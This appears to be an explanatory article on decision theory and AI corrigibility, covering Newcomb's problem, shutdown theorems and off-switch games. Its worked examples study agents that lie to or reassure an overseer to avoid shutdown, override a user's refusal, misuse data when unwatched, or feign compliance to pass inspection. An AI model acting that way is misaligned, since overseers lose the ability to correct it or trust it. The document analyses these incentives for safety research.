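# Should an agent treat its influence on human choices as a reason to act? The decision-theoretic arguments

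## How an agent's act can work through a person's choice

Decision theory is the study of how an agent, such as a person, a firm or a computer program, should choose between acts when it can't be certain what each will lead to. The agent needs a set of acts to choose from, beliefs about what follows from them, and a utility function, which puts a number on how much it values each outcome. The usual rule is to choose the act with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities of the act's possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome.

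The outcome of an agent's act often depends on what somebody else decides. A job applicant gains if the interviewer says yes. A program that learns from human ratings gains if the raters approve of its answers, and a program with an off switch gains or loses, by its own utility function, depending on whether anyone uses the switch. In such cases an act can benefit the agent by influencing a choice, that is, by making a difference (ordinarily a causal one) to what a person decides. Decision theorists and designers of artificial agents disagree about whether such a gain should count in favour of the act. The disagreement matters most where the person is the agent's overseer, meaning whoever evaluates it or can shut it down. An overseer is there as a check on the agent, and that check may be of little use if the agent treats her decision as just another thing to influence.

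### Causal diagrams, and observing versus setting

A causal diagram is a graph whose nodes stand for variables and whose arrows show which variables directly affect which. The arrows never form a loop. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) uses an example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A burglar or a small earthquake can set off an alarm, which affects whether the security company calls, so arrows run from burglar and earthquake to alarm, and from alarm to call. To calculate anything from the diagram, one also needs the probability of each node's values given the values of the nodes that point into it.

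Suppose a burglar comes on 1% of nights and always sets off the alarm, and earthquakes set it off on 1% of the other nights. A householder who hears the alarm should put the chance of a burglar at about 50%, because burglars cause about half of all alarms. But if a technician sets off the alarm as a test, the chance of a burglar stays at 1%, although the security company may still call. Pearl writes the technician's act as do(alarm = ringing). The notation do(X = x) means setting X to the value x from outside, which removes every arrow into X from the causal diagram. This can change X's effects but not its causes, whereas observing X gives evidence about both.

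The same difference appears in ordinary English. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, an article from a website of technical explanations, contrasts two sentences that philosophers often use. The first, "If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, somebody else did," is close to certain, because Kennedy was shot. The second, "If Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, somebody else would have," is a claim about what would have happened if Oswald had acted differently, and most people doubt it.

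We can add an agent to such a diagram by marking some nodes as decisions, which the agent controls, and others as utilities, whose sum it tries to maximize. The remaining nodes are chance nodes, and arrows into a decision show what the agent knows when it decides. Everitt and his co-authors call the result a causal influence diagram. In one of their examples, a program recommends a calorie intake (the decision) to improve a user's fitness (the utility). The right intake depends on how active the user is, but the program receives only a step count.

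### Three decision theories and Newcomb's problem

A denotes the agent's act and U its utility. The three main decision theories all maximise an expected utility but differ in what they hold fixed while the agent compares its options.

Evidential decision theory (EDT): choose the act on condition of which expected utility is highest, whether or not the act causes the outcome. The agent maximises

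E[U | A = a].

Causal decision theory (CDT): choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* puts the point, the probabilities of outcomes depend on the option causally and not merely evidentially. The agent maximises

E[U | do(A = a)].

Functional decision theory (FDT): choose as if fixing the output of one's decision procedure wherever anyone computes it, including in accurate predictions of oneself. With π for the agent's policy, the rule that takes it from what it observes to what it does, the agent maximises

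E[U | do(π = p)].

This last formula follows *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023). The original proposal, in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), sets only the procedure's output on the agent's present input, but this difference does not matter for the cases below.

The three theories agree in everyday choices but disagree in Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent must choose whether to take both of two boxes, A and B, or only B. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. Its contents were fixed before the agent chooses, by a predictor who has been right 99% of the time. She put the million in box B if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty.

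An agent following EDT treats its own act as evidence about whether box B is full. If it takes only box B, the chance that the box is full is 0.99, so the expected payoff is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. (Yudkowsky and Soares print $999,000, but their probabilities give $990,000.) If it takes both boxes, the chance that box B is full is 0.01, so the expected payoff is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. The agent therefore takes only box B.

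Let q be the probability that box B is full. CDT treats the act as set from outside, which cuts the link between the act and the traits of the agent that the predictor relied on, so q is the same for both options. Taking one box is worth q × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth q × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking both is therefore worth $1,000 more whatever q is, so the agent takes both.

FDT gives the same expected payoffs as EDT, $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both, but for a different reason. The agent supposes that its decision procedure outputs "one box". Because the predictor used an accurate model of that procedure, her prediction changes along with the act. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the model to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe doing the same sum. Neither affects the other, but anyone who imagines one giving a different answer should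 imagine the other giving that answer too.

Two variants separate FDT from EDT. In the first, both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills box B only if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind when it sees both boxes full. An EDT agent that sees the million learns nothing more about the box from its own act, so it takes both boxes. An FDT agent still takes only box B, because the predictor fills the box only for agents with that policy. MacDermott and colleagues calculate that an agent that binds itself beforehand to leaving the $1,000 beside a full box can expect $990,010, against roughly $11,000 without the commitment.

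The smoking lesion problem has no predictor. A lesion makes people love smoking and also gives them cancer, while smoking does no harm. An agent following the standard form of EDT refrains, because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. Agents following CDT or FDT smoke, because the lesion does not depend on the act and contains no model of the agent's reasoning.

| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Both boxes transparent | Smoking lesion |
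|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | one box | both boxes | refrain |
| CDT | both boxes | both boxes | smoke |
| FDT | one box | one box | smoke |

Which of these is rational is still disputed. One-boxers usually leave with a million dollars and two-boxers with a thousand, which Yudkowsky and Soares take as strong evidence for one-boxing. *On Functional Decision Theory* gives the two-boxer's reply for the transparent case, which is that taking both boxes guarantees $1,000 more than taking one, and that this argument holds even though most people who choose irrationally end up rich. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* adds that FDT sometimes recommends an option that is certain to give less utility than another. FDT's proponents also concede that, while experiments can reveal what causes what, no one has a comparable method for finding out what would change if a given procedure had a different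 output.

### The overseer example

Newcomb's problem has little to do with supervision, so this section uses a small numerical case in which an overseer can shut an agent down. The agent acts once. It can leave the overseer alone, reassure her or alarm her, and she then decides whether to press the shutdown button.

| Act | Probability that she presses | Cost to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Leave | 0.5 | 0 |
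| Reassure | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Alarm | 0.9 | 0.5 |

Continuing to run is worth 10 to the agent, and being shut down is worth 4. Any value the agent loses by choosing Reassure or Alarm is lost whatever the person then decides.

The causal diagram has a decision node A for the agent's act, a node B for the overseer's decision about the button, and a utility node U. An arrow from A to U represents the utility the agent loses directly by acting. Another arrow runs from A to B, because the act affects the overseer's decision, and a third runs from B to U, because her decision determines whether the agent gets 10 or 4. The path from A through B to U represents the agent's influence on her choice, and the question is whether the agent should treat that influence as a reason to act.

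Reassure could mean showing her sound test results or lying to her, and the table does not show which. It also does not show whether she would be right to press. The agent's utility includes neither fact, though both matter when judging its conduct.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) describes a similar example from the philosopher Elliott Thornley. An agent can leave a shutdown button alone, try to prevent it from being pressed, which lowers the chance of shutdown, or try to press it, which raises the chance. Thornley's agent may act on the button directly, whereas the agent in the overseer example can affect shutdown only through a person's decision.

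### Cause, evidence and policy

In the diagram, the agent's act is a cause of the overseer's choice, because she sees what the agent does before she decides. All three decision theories count this link, since intervening on the act, conditioning on it, and intervening on the policy each change the probability that she presses.

The case changes if the overseer decides before the agent acts. On Monday she reads the logs of earlier tests, predicts what the agent will do on Tuesday, and makes a final decision about the button. The agent's act on Tuesday cannot affect that decision, but if her predictions are any good, the act is evidence of what she predicted and therefore of what she decided. If she tends to spare agents that she expects to leave her alone, an agent following EDT has a reason to leave her alone, much as it has a reason to take one box in Newcomb's problem. An agent following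 CDT has no such reason, because its act cannot affect her decision.

The overseer might also have studied the rule by which the agent chooses, not just its record. MacDermott and colleagues point out that people can inspect and copy an AI system's source code or trained weights, so such systems may often face situations that are thought experiments for humans. If she has studied the rule, her decision responds to the agent's policy, and Tuesday's act is one instance of the policy she has modelled. An agent following FDT chooses the policy that would lead to the best outcome if she had found it.

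To show how these links differ, MacDermott and colleagues add a node for the agent's decision rule, with one arrow to the act and another to the process that produces the prediction. Conditioning on the act gives evidence about the rule, and therefore about the prediction. Intervening on the act cuts the arrow from the rule to the act, so the prediction doesn't change. Intervening on the rule changes both the act and the prediction.

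Reasoning from evidence and reasoning from policy often favour the same act, which makes them easy to confuse, but they differ once the agent knows what the overseer decided. Suppose she leaves a note on Monday saying that she has spared the agent because her model predicted it would behave well on reading such a note. Once the agent has read the note, its act is no longer evidence about her decision. Its policy was still part of her reason for sparing it, however, and an agent following FDT behaves well for that reason.

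### Corrigibility, and why the gain is a problem

In the study of AI safety an agent is corrigible if it accepts correction and shutdown without resisting, deceiving or manipulating the people in charge. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, set four minimum conditions:

1. The agent tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
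3. It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least tells the programmers.
4. It preserves their ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or builds new systems, which must be corrigible too.

An agent that gains from changing the overseer's mind has a standing motive to break the second condition, and Soares and colleagues prove a small theorem about when it will act on it. They compare a default act with a manipulative act that costs the agent something but makes the programmers less likely to press the button. Let p be the chance of running on under the default act, and δ the amount by which manipulation raises that chance. Let χ be the cost of manipulating, which in their model falls on the agent only if it runs on. If running on after the manipulation is worth v and shutdown is worth c, the agent prefers to manipulate whenever

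δ × (v − c) > p × χ.

The left side is the extra chance of continuing to run, multiplied by how much more the agent values running than shutdown. The right side is the expected loss from manipulation. The smaller that loss, the closer c must be to v for the agent to have no reason to manipulate. Raising c too far creates the opposite motive. If the agent values shutdown much more than running, it will accept a loss to have its button pressed, and if it cannot press the button itself, it may deliberately cause harm so that the programmers will.

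The same incentive makes the other conditions harder to meet. An agent that benefits from continuing to run has no reason of its own to welcome attempts to turn it off, to repair a broken shutdown button, or to ensure that the systems it builds will stop on command.

Soares and his co-authors think it is a poor plan to leave an agent with a motive to deceive and add a penalty for deception to its utility function. The agent would still gain if the programmers came to believe the wrong thing, so it would have a reason to search for ways of misleading them that the definition of deception misses. They would rather build a system that never runs this search, even if they expected the search to fail. This is an engineering judgement, not a result they prove, but it explains why so much of the later work addresses the agent's reasons as well as its behaviour.

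The theorem has limits. Soares and his co-authors acknowledge that an act can fit their description without being manipulative. For example, an agent might take extra trouble to make a new subsystem corrigible, and the programmers might see this and decide not to press the button. Thorstad doubts how far arguments of this kind apply. He argues that an agent may have many goals, including respect for human preferences, so even if staying on would serve one goal, it might not serve them all together. He also drops the demand that an agent never bring about its own shutdown, because encouraging shutdown may be desirable when the agent's actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe, so on his view some cases of Alarm would be good conduct.

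### Positions on influence

An agent that follows plain CDT treats influence on the overseer like any other effect, so if Reassure makes her less likely to press, that is a reason to choose it. Agents that follow EDT or FDT can also consider what she has predicted about them, even when they act too late to change her decision. Under lonely causal decision theory (LCDT), the agent chooses using a model that leaves out its influence on every other decision, including its own later ones. Utility indifference keeps that influence in the model but adds a compensating term to the agent's utility, so that the agent expects the same utility whichever way the overseer decides. Under another proposal, the agent plans as if something outside the situation had set her choice and nothing the agent does could affect it. Under Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), the agent has no preference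 between histories that end at different times, and so has none between an early shutdown and a late one.

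## Counting effects on people like any other effect

The simplest position is that an agent should count its effects on people's choices like any other effect. The agent predicts how each act would change what people decide and what those decisions would lead to, then includes the results in the act's expected utility, just as it includes the time or fuel the act would use. All three decision theories require this when the agent acts before the person decides.

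### Why a planner needs these effects

People do much of their good to one another by changing what others choose. A warning helps only if somebody heeds it, a lesson helps only if the pupil then does something differently, and a request for help is an attempt to get someone to decide to give it. An agent that left such effects out of its model would plan badly. Suppose a navigation program detects ice on a bridge. The driver has a 90% chance of crossing the bridge without a warning and a 10% chance with one. Crossing leaves her 20 units worse off on average than taking the other road, and a warning leaves her 1 unit worse off because it distracts her. The expected utility is then −18 without a warning and −3 with one, so the program should warn her. If its model held her chance of crossing at 90% whatever it did, the expected utility of warning her would be −19, and the program would not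 warn her.

Such a program would also have no reason to ask a question, because the answer depends on a person's choice. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies a person and an AI system that share the same payoff but see different parts of the situation. It proves that allowing them a wider range of messages never lowers the best payoff they can reach together, and sometimes raises it. Messages in the model have no direct effect on the payoff, so any gain comes from what the recipient then does. However, the proof requires a shared payoff, which an agent and its overseer may not have.

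### Solving the overseer example

In the overseer example the agent has a utility function of its own. If the overseer presses the button with probability p, and the act costs the agent k, the act's expected utility is

(1 − p) × 10 + p × 4 − k.

| Act | From running on | From shutdown | Cost | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave | 5 | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| Reassure | 9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 8.9 |
| Alarm | 1 | 3.6 | 0.5 | 4.1 |

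The agent reassures her because doing so raises its chance of continuing to run by 0.4. Continuing to run has 6 more units of utility than shutdown, so this influence adds 2.4 to the agent's expected utility, while the act of reassuring her subtracts only 0.5. If lying subtracted 0.4, reporting honestly subtracted 0.5, and both had the same effect on her, the agent would lie.

Changing the value of shutdown does not help much, as the theorem of Soares and colleagues would suggest. The agent leaves her alone only if shutdown is worth between 8.75 and 11.25. If Reassure and Alarm carried no penalty, shutdown would have to be worth exactly 10.

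### Thornley's theorem

The pattern does not depend on these numbers, or even on the agent having a utility function. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves a general result about his button example, which he calls a Shutdown-Influencing State. The agent expects the button to be pressed with probability g if it leaves the button alone, a lower probability f if it tries to prevent a press, and a higher probability h if it tries to cause one. A press shuts the agent down at once, and otherwise it carries on. The agent's act changes the chances of these two results but not what follows either one.

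Thornley states his conditions in terms of lotteries. A lottery here is a set of possible histories with a probability for each. He assumes six things about the agent:

1. *Option Set Independence.* Its preference between two lotteries does not depend on which others are available.
2. *Backward Induction.* It thinks at least one step ahead, predicting what it would get or choose after each act, and judges the act accordingly.
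3. *Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation.* It has no objection to tampering as such. If two histories differ only in whether it tried to tamper with the button, it likes them equally.
4. *Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries.* Moving probability between prospects that it likes equally makes no difference to it.
5. *Transitivity.* If it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
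6. *Better Chances.* It prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X, with Y as the alternative, to a lower one.

Thornley proves that such an agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects to happen without one, and will reliably try to cause a press if it prefers what it expects to happen after one.

To see why, let P be what the agent expects if someone presses the button and N what it expects if nobody does. Each of the three acts has its own version of P and of N. The versions of P differ only in which act the agent chose, so by conditions 3 and 4 it is indifferent between them, and the same goes for N. By Transitivity, if the agent prefers N to P for one act, it does so for all. Suppose it does. By Backward Induction, the agent treats preventing as a lottery that gives P with probability f and N otherwise. Leaving the button alone is the same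 lottery with g in place of f. Since f is smaller than g, preventing gives a better chance of N, so by Better Chances the agent prefers it. The same argument shows that it prefers preventing a press to causing one. If the agent instead prefers P to N, the same reasoning gives the opposite preferences between acts. Option Set Independence lets the proof compare lotteries two at a time.

An agent with no preference between shutdown and carrying on would escape the theorem, but Thornley argues that useful agents will often have such a preference. For example, an agent built to discover facts might compare six short histories, in which it discovers from 0 to 5 facts, with six long ones covering the same range. Among histories of the same length, it prefers more facts to fewer. If its preferences are also transitive and complete, meaning that it either prefers one of any two prospects or is exactly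 indifferent between them, then it can be indifferent between each short history and at most one long history. It can therefore lack a preference in at most 6 of the 36 pairs of a short and a long history. POST avoids this result by giving up completeness.

The overseer example is not quite a Shutdown-Influencing State, because the agent has to give something up to reassure or alarm the overseer. Thornley has another theorem for influence that requires a sacrifice, which depends on how patient the agent is. A reasonably patient fact-finder would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, and would also give up today's 50 to prevent a shutdown tomorrow if that let it discover the 101. The more patient the agent is, the more it will give up, but impatient agents are less useful.

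Thornley argues that designers can be sure an agent won't manipulate the button only if they are sure it violates at least one of the conditions. An agent that violated Backward Induction could not plan even one step ahead, and one that violated Better Chances would hardly act sensibly under uncertainty. The obvious choice is to make the agent violate the third condition by training it to dislike tampering, but Thornley doubts that designers could rely on the result. An agent penalised for blocking a button might learn to avoid only that method and still be willing to use misleading arguments, threats or a decoy button. Even a general dislike of tampering might be too weak to stop the agent when it found an unusually good opportunity.

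### Treating the person's choice as information

In the overseer example, the agent knows how much it values continuing to run and being shut down, so the overseer's decision gives it no reason to revise either value. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead considers an agent that tries to maximise a person's utility but is unsure what she wants.

An agent considering an act can take it at once, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or propose the act and wait for the person to allow it or switch the agent off. A rational person allows the act only if it would not make her worse off.

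Suppose the act is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching off gives 0. Deferring gives 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because she stops the act exactly when it would do harm. The agent therefore keeps its off switch working and lets her decide.

Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors prove this in general for a rational person. If V is the value of the act to her, the advantage of deferring over the agent's next best option is

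Δ = min{E[V | V > 0] × Pr(V > 0), E[−V | V < 0] × Pr(V < 0)}.

The first term is what the agent gains by deferring rather than switching itself off, since deferring lets good acts through. The second is what it gains by deferring rather than acting at once, since deferring stops bad acts. In the example the terms are 6 and 4, so Δ is 4. Neither term can be negative, so deferring is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better whenever the agent thinks the act might help but might also harm.

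Whether the agent should defer depends on the link between her choice and the act's value. If she pressed the switch at random half the time, deferring would give 0.5 × 2 = 1, and the agent would do better to act at once. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors compare a random press to a lightning strike, which gives the agent no evidence about whether its plan was good.

The result is compatible with Thornley's theorem because the off-switch game is not a Shutdown-Influencing State. In such a state, preventing a press doesn't change what the agent can expect if nobody presses, but in the game it does. If the person was free to press and chose not to, the act is worth 10. If the agent has disabled the switch, the absence of a press is no evidence of the act's value, and the act is worth 2 on average. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025)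 describes the shutdown problem without an option to defer as the standard version, and treats it as a special case of an assistance game, in which an AI system tries to serve a person whose preferences it does not fully know.

An agent in the off-switch game still counts its influence on the person's choice, but it no longer gains by misleading her. If it persuaded her to approve the act regardless of the act's value, its expected value would be only 2, without the 4 that her judgement adds. If she sometimes misjudged acts, the agent would gain by giving her sound evidence. But the game takes her preferences as fixed. Neth (2025) points out in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that a proposal might change what a person wants, and that an agent scored on satisfying her might have a reason to make her easier to satisfy.

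### How reliable the person has to be

Now suppose the person makes the wrong decision at rate e, whether the act is good or bad. Deferring gives

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e.

This equals 2, the value of acting at once, when e = 0.4. If she errs more often than that, the agent does better by acting without asking. The break-even rate falls as the agent grows more confident. If it is 95% sure the act is good, acting is worth 9 and deferring is worth 9.5 − 10e, so it defers only if she errs less than 5% of the time. Since the gains and losses here are equal in size, the agent defers as long as she is less likely to be wrong than it is.

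Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors accept that agents should sometimes refuse to defer. Their example is a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. They also analyse a person who errs mostly when little is at stake. If the agent's belief about the act's value is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of deferring becomes

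Δ = σ² × E[π′(V)] − |μ| × Pr(C).

Here π(V) is the probability that she allows an act of value V, and π′(V) is the rate at which that probability rises with V. C is the event that she overrules what the agent would have done on its own. The subtracted term is the loss her corrections would cause if they were unrelated to the act's value. The other term grows with the agent's uncertainty and with how well her choices track what is good for her.

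Making an agent as uncertain as possible would make it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors modelled a designer who programs an agent for a customer whose preferences are not known in advance. The agent produced the most value when its uncertainty was exactly what the evidence justified. Adding more uncertainty strengthened its incentive to wait but reduced the value it produced, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

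### Neth's objections

Neth thinks the result is too fragile to serve as a safety guarantee. In his example, Rob, a personal assistant program, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 90. Booking at once is worth 40 on average. If her answer always matches her preference, asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, so Rob asks, but only by half a point. If her answer is misleading with probability ε, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε, and Rob books without asking once ε exceeds about 1.2%. Alice might lie or deceive herself, or Rob might mishear her.

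The example also shows that an agent can have good reason to listen to a person and still override her. With ε at 2%, Rob loses nothing by hearing Alice's answer as long as it remains free to ignore it. But Rob would book even after a refusal, because booking would still have an expected value of about 2.8, given that Rob finds it fairly likely that she did not mean the refusal. If Rob's beliefs are sound, overriding her serves Alice well by her own standards, since deferring to her answer would leave her about a third of a point worse off on average.

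Neth replies that nobody can take the soundness of those beliefs for granted. The off-switch game was supposed to spare designers from specifying exactly what people want. But once people can send misleading signals, whether the agent defers depends on its prior, meaning its beliefs about their preferences before they signal anything. A correct prior is presumably as hard to specify as a correct utility function. The danger is greatest with acts that people cannot undo after discovering that the agent was overconfident, such as a climate intervention that permanently turns the sky orange.

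Neth also questions whether advanced agents would always want to learn what people prefer. The statistician I. J. Good's theorem that free information never hurts assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain to revise its beliefs by the rules of probability. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case can reasonably avoid evidence that might mislead it. Exact revision by those rules is also computationally intractable in general, so a realistic agent should expect to fall short of it at times. This argument shows that a guarantee could fail, but not how often it would. Neth says that errors in what people signal are common enough to make failures a real prospect.

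### When the agent's beliefs are wrong

The earlier example shows how a bad prior can lead the agent to the worse choice. Suppose the act has a 60% chance of being good, but the agent is 99% sure that it is good. The person errs 5% of the time, and the agent knows this. It calculates that acting is worth 9.8 and deferring 9.4, so it acts. At the true probability, acting is worth only 2 and deferring 5.5.

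More evidence does not always correct such an agent. Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) concerns cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the framework behind the off-switch game, in which an AI system infers a person's preferences from her behaviour. In one of its examples, there is a 10% chance that the system's reward function contains a sign error. The system has the correct prior about the person's preferences but does not account for the possible error. When the error is present, the system takes the same actions whatever she orders and whatever it comes to believe about her preferences. It may disobey her even if it understands her preferences perfectly, because it treats the formula that turns them into reward as certain.

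Another weakness is that the person's decision in the off-switch game is the agent's only evidence about what she wants, which Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors acknowledge as an important limitation. If she errs 10% of the time, deferring is worth 5 in the worked example. The agent would expect 6 if it could disable the switch, learn her preferences perfectly from her correspondence and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) says the result requires that the agent has no such alternative, that its uncertainty is well calibrated, and that the person's interventions are rational enough to be informative. It adds that inferring both what a person wants and how rational she is from her behaviour requires normative assumptions.

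### When the agent knows things that the person does not

The person in the original game knows everything that the agent knows. Garber and his co-authors drop this assumption but keep the person rational and the payoffs shared. In their File Deletion Game, a user wants an AI assistant to delete some files. She knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and the assistant knows whether the code it has obtained is for the older or the newer version. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it has these payoffs:

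| Operating system | Older code | Newer code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for permission, the user learns nothing about the code from its waiting. Her best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and approve on 2.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. They do better if the assistant runs older code without asking and waits only when the code is newer. The average payoff is then 7/4, the highest they can reach without exchanging messages. So an assistant that shares the user's interests exactly, and whose user makes no mistakes, still acts without asking her half the time.

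The assistant can solve the problem here by telling her what it has found, if it is allowed to. She can then approve only compatible code, for an average payoff of 2, and the assistant can always defer. Garber and his co-authors prove that, in general, an assistant can always defer when it can pass on everything it has observed. They also prove that it loses nothing by always deferring to a person who already knows everything relevant that it knows. An assistant never needs to defer if it knows everything relevant that the person knows.

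Between those extremes, giving the person more information can make the assistant defer less. In a variant of the game with three versions of the operating system, the assistant does best to always wait when the user can see only the first digit of the version number. When she can see the whole number, it does best to run one type of code without asking and wait only with the other. She can then infer from its waiting which type of code it has, and she knows enough about her system to use that information. The average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3.

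Garber and his co-authors also consider a person who ignores what the assistant's behaviour reveals. Giving her more information can lower the shared payoff, so the assistant might have a reason to keep her less informed for her own benefit. Many people would object to this kind of influence, but the shared payoff gives the assistant no reason to avoid it.

### What a shutdown request changes

Thorstad does not dispute Thornley's proof, but he questions how much it implies about an agent that somebody has asked to shut down. For example, his dog would rather eat something disgusting it has picked up on a walk than leave it, but once he tells the dog to drop it, the dog prefers to obey and does so. Thornley's theorem concerns what an agent prefers when nobody has asked it for anything. Thorstad therefore adds an earlier step in which a person may ask the agent to shut down.

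A shutdown request can change what the agent believes. People who ask for a shutdown usually have a reason, so the agent should think it more likely that carrying on would end badly. Suppose we add a possible disaster to the overseer example, so that continuing to run is worth 10 if all goes well and −100 if it leads to disaster, and the agent at first ignores the second possibility. If a request raises its estimate of the chance of disaster above about 4.3%, it will leave the overseer alone rather than reassure her. Above about 6.6%, it will alarm her so that she presses the button. The agent still satisfies all six of Thornley's conditions but has changed its mind about which outcome is better.

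The request also becomes part of the history the agent is judging. An agent that cares about respecting people's preferences may see nothing wrong with tampering with a button when nobody has asked for anything, but object to tampering after someone has asked it to stop. It then violates the third condition, because it is no longer indifferent between two histories that differ only in whether it tampered.

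Thorstad's argument assumes that the agent treats a shutdown request as credible evidence of harm and cares about that harm. If continuing to run is worth 10 to the agent whatever happens to people, a request gives it no reason to stop. For the history to matter, the agent must care about human preferences enough to outweigh what it would lose by shutting down. Thorstad thinks that those who expect agents to resist shutdown in a catastrophe have to defend the opposite assumptions. In his view, an agent can sometimes disobey people without being so indifferent to them that it would cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. He compares this to his dog, which is sometimes disobedient but will not eat him. This is a fair criticism of anyone who infers catastrophe from the theorem alone, but experiments on shutdown resistance are needed to find out what training produces.

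People choose whether to ask for a shutdown, and the agent may be able to influence that choice too. If the agent wants to avoid harm and treats requests as evidence of harm, it has a reason to let people speak freely, much as in the off-switch game. But if it only dislikes disobeying, it has a reason to make sure that nobody asks. Thorstad's definition of the shutdown problem requires that agents not prevent requests, and a preference for obeying requests is not enough to ensure that.

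## Counting what the evaluator predicts about the agent

Evaluators often decide before the agent acts, based on what they expect it to do. A bank lends to people it expects to repay, and an overseer may give an AI system access to sensitive data only if she thinks it will follow her rules. The agent can't change such a decision later, but under EDT and FDT the decision's correlation with the agent's act or policy still counts.

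### The access example

Suppose an overseer is deciding whether to give an agent access to a company's customer records. On Monday she studies the agent and predicts whether it will comply with her rules, and she grants access only if she expects it to. Whatever the agent is going to do, she has a 90% chance of predicting it correctly. On Tuesday, before it learns what she decided, the agent submits a program that will run if it has access. The program can comply with the rules or misuse the records. Access is worth 10 to the agent, misuse adds 1, and no access is worth 0.

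| Program | Chance that she granted access | Value of access | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | 0.9 | 10 | 9 |
| Misuse | 0.1 | 11 | 1.1 |

An agent following EDT uses these figures and complies. An agent following CDT reasons that Tuesday's program cannot affect Monday's decision. If q is the probability that the agent has access, complying is worth 10q and misuse is worth 11q, so misuse is better at every q above 0. This is the argument for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

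FDT agrees with EDT here, provided the overseer based her prediction on an accurate model of the agent's decision procedure, because she would probably have granted access to an agent whose procedure outputs "comply".

The overseer does not need to be a very good predictor. If she is right with probability a, complying is worth 10a and misuse is worth 11(1 − a), so an agent following EDT or FDT complies once a exceeds about 52.4%. The required accuracy rises with the gain from misuse. At 90% accuracy the agent complies only if misuse adds less than 80, and at 99% only if it adds less than 980. An overseer who relies on this reasoning therefore needs some idea of what the agent could gain by betraying her, and she might fail to foresee an unusually good opportunity.

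### Compliance when nobody is watching

Now suppose the agent learns, before it chooses, that it has access. Misuse is then worth 11 and compliance 10, so agents following EDT or CDT misuse the records. An agent following FDT still complies, because a policy of complying is worth 9 on average, against 1.1 for a policy of misuse. For the same kind of reason, it takes only one box when both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent.

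This is the main attraction of such reasoning for anyone who supervises an agent. Monitoring takes resources and leaves gaps. If an agent following CDT is certain that nobody will discover or punish what it does, and misuse would benefit it, it has no reason to comply. An agent following FDT has a reason that doesn't depend on being watched, because the overseer already took its policy into account when predicting what it would do. According to *On Functional Decision Theory*, the intuition behind FDT is that we should judge whether a pattern of behaviour is rational by how good it is for the agent, but an overseer can benefit from the pattern without accepting that standard.

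The evaluator benefits only if her prediction depends on what the agent would actually do. Suppose she bases her prediction on old test scores that the agent has never seen, and agents with high scores usually comply. An agent following EDT that doesn't yet know whether it has access to the records may comply, because complying is evidence that its score was high. An agent following FDT misuses the records, because its score would be the same whatever its procedure now recommends. The smoking lesion problem separates the two theories in the same way.

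The agent also has a motive to look compliant without being so, because if it could pass her inspection and then misuse the records, it would get 11, more than it could ever get by complying honestly. She can therefore rely on its reasoning about her prediction only to the extent that she can distinguish an agent that will comply from one that has learned what she looks for. Anyone who understood an agent that well might do better to use the knowledge to build one that didn't want to misuse the records at all.

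### Agents that might be part of the prediction

A causal decision theorist can reach the same conclusion by another route. If the overseer predicts the agent by running a simulation of it, the agent may be unable to tell whether it is the real agent or the simulation. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, apply this idea to Newcomb's problem. An agent in the simulation causes the predictor to fill the opaque box by taking only that box. If the agent gives each possibility a probability of 0.5, one-boxing is better by

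0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

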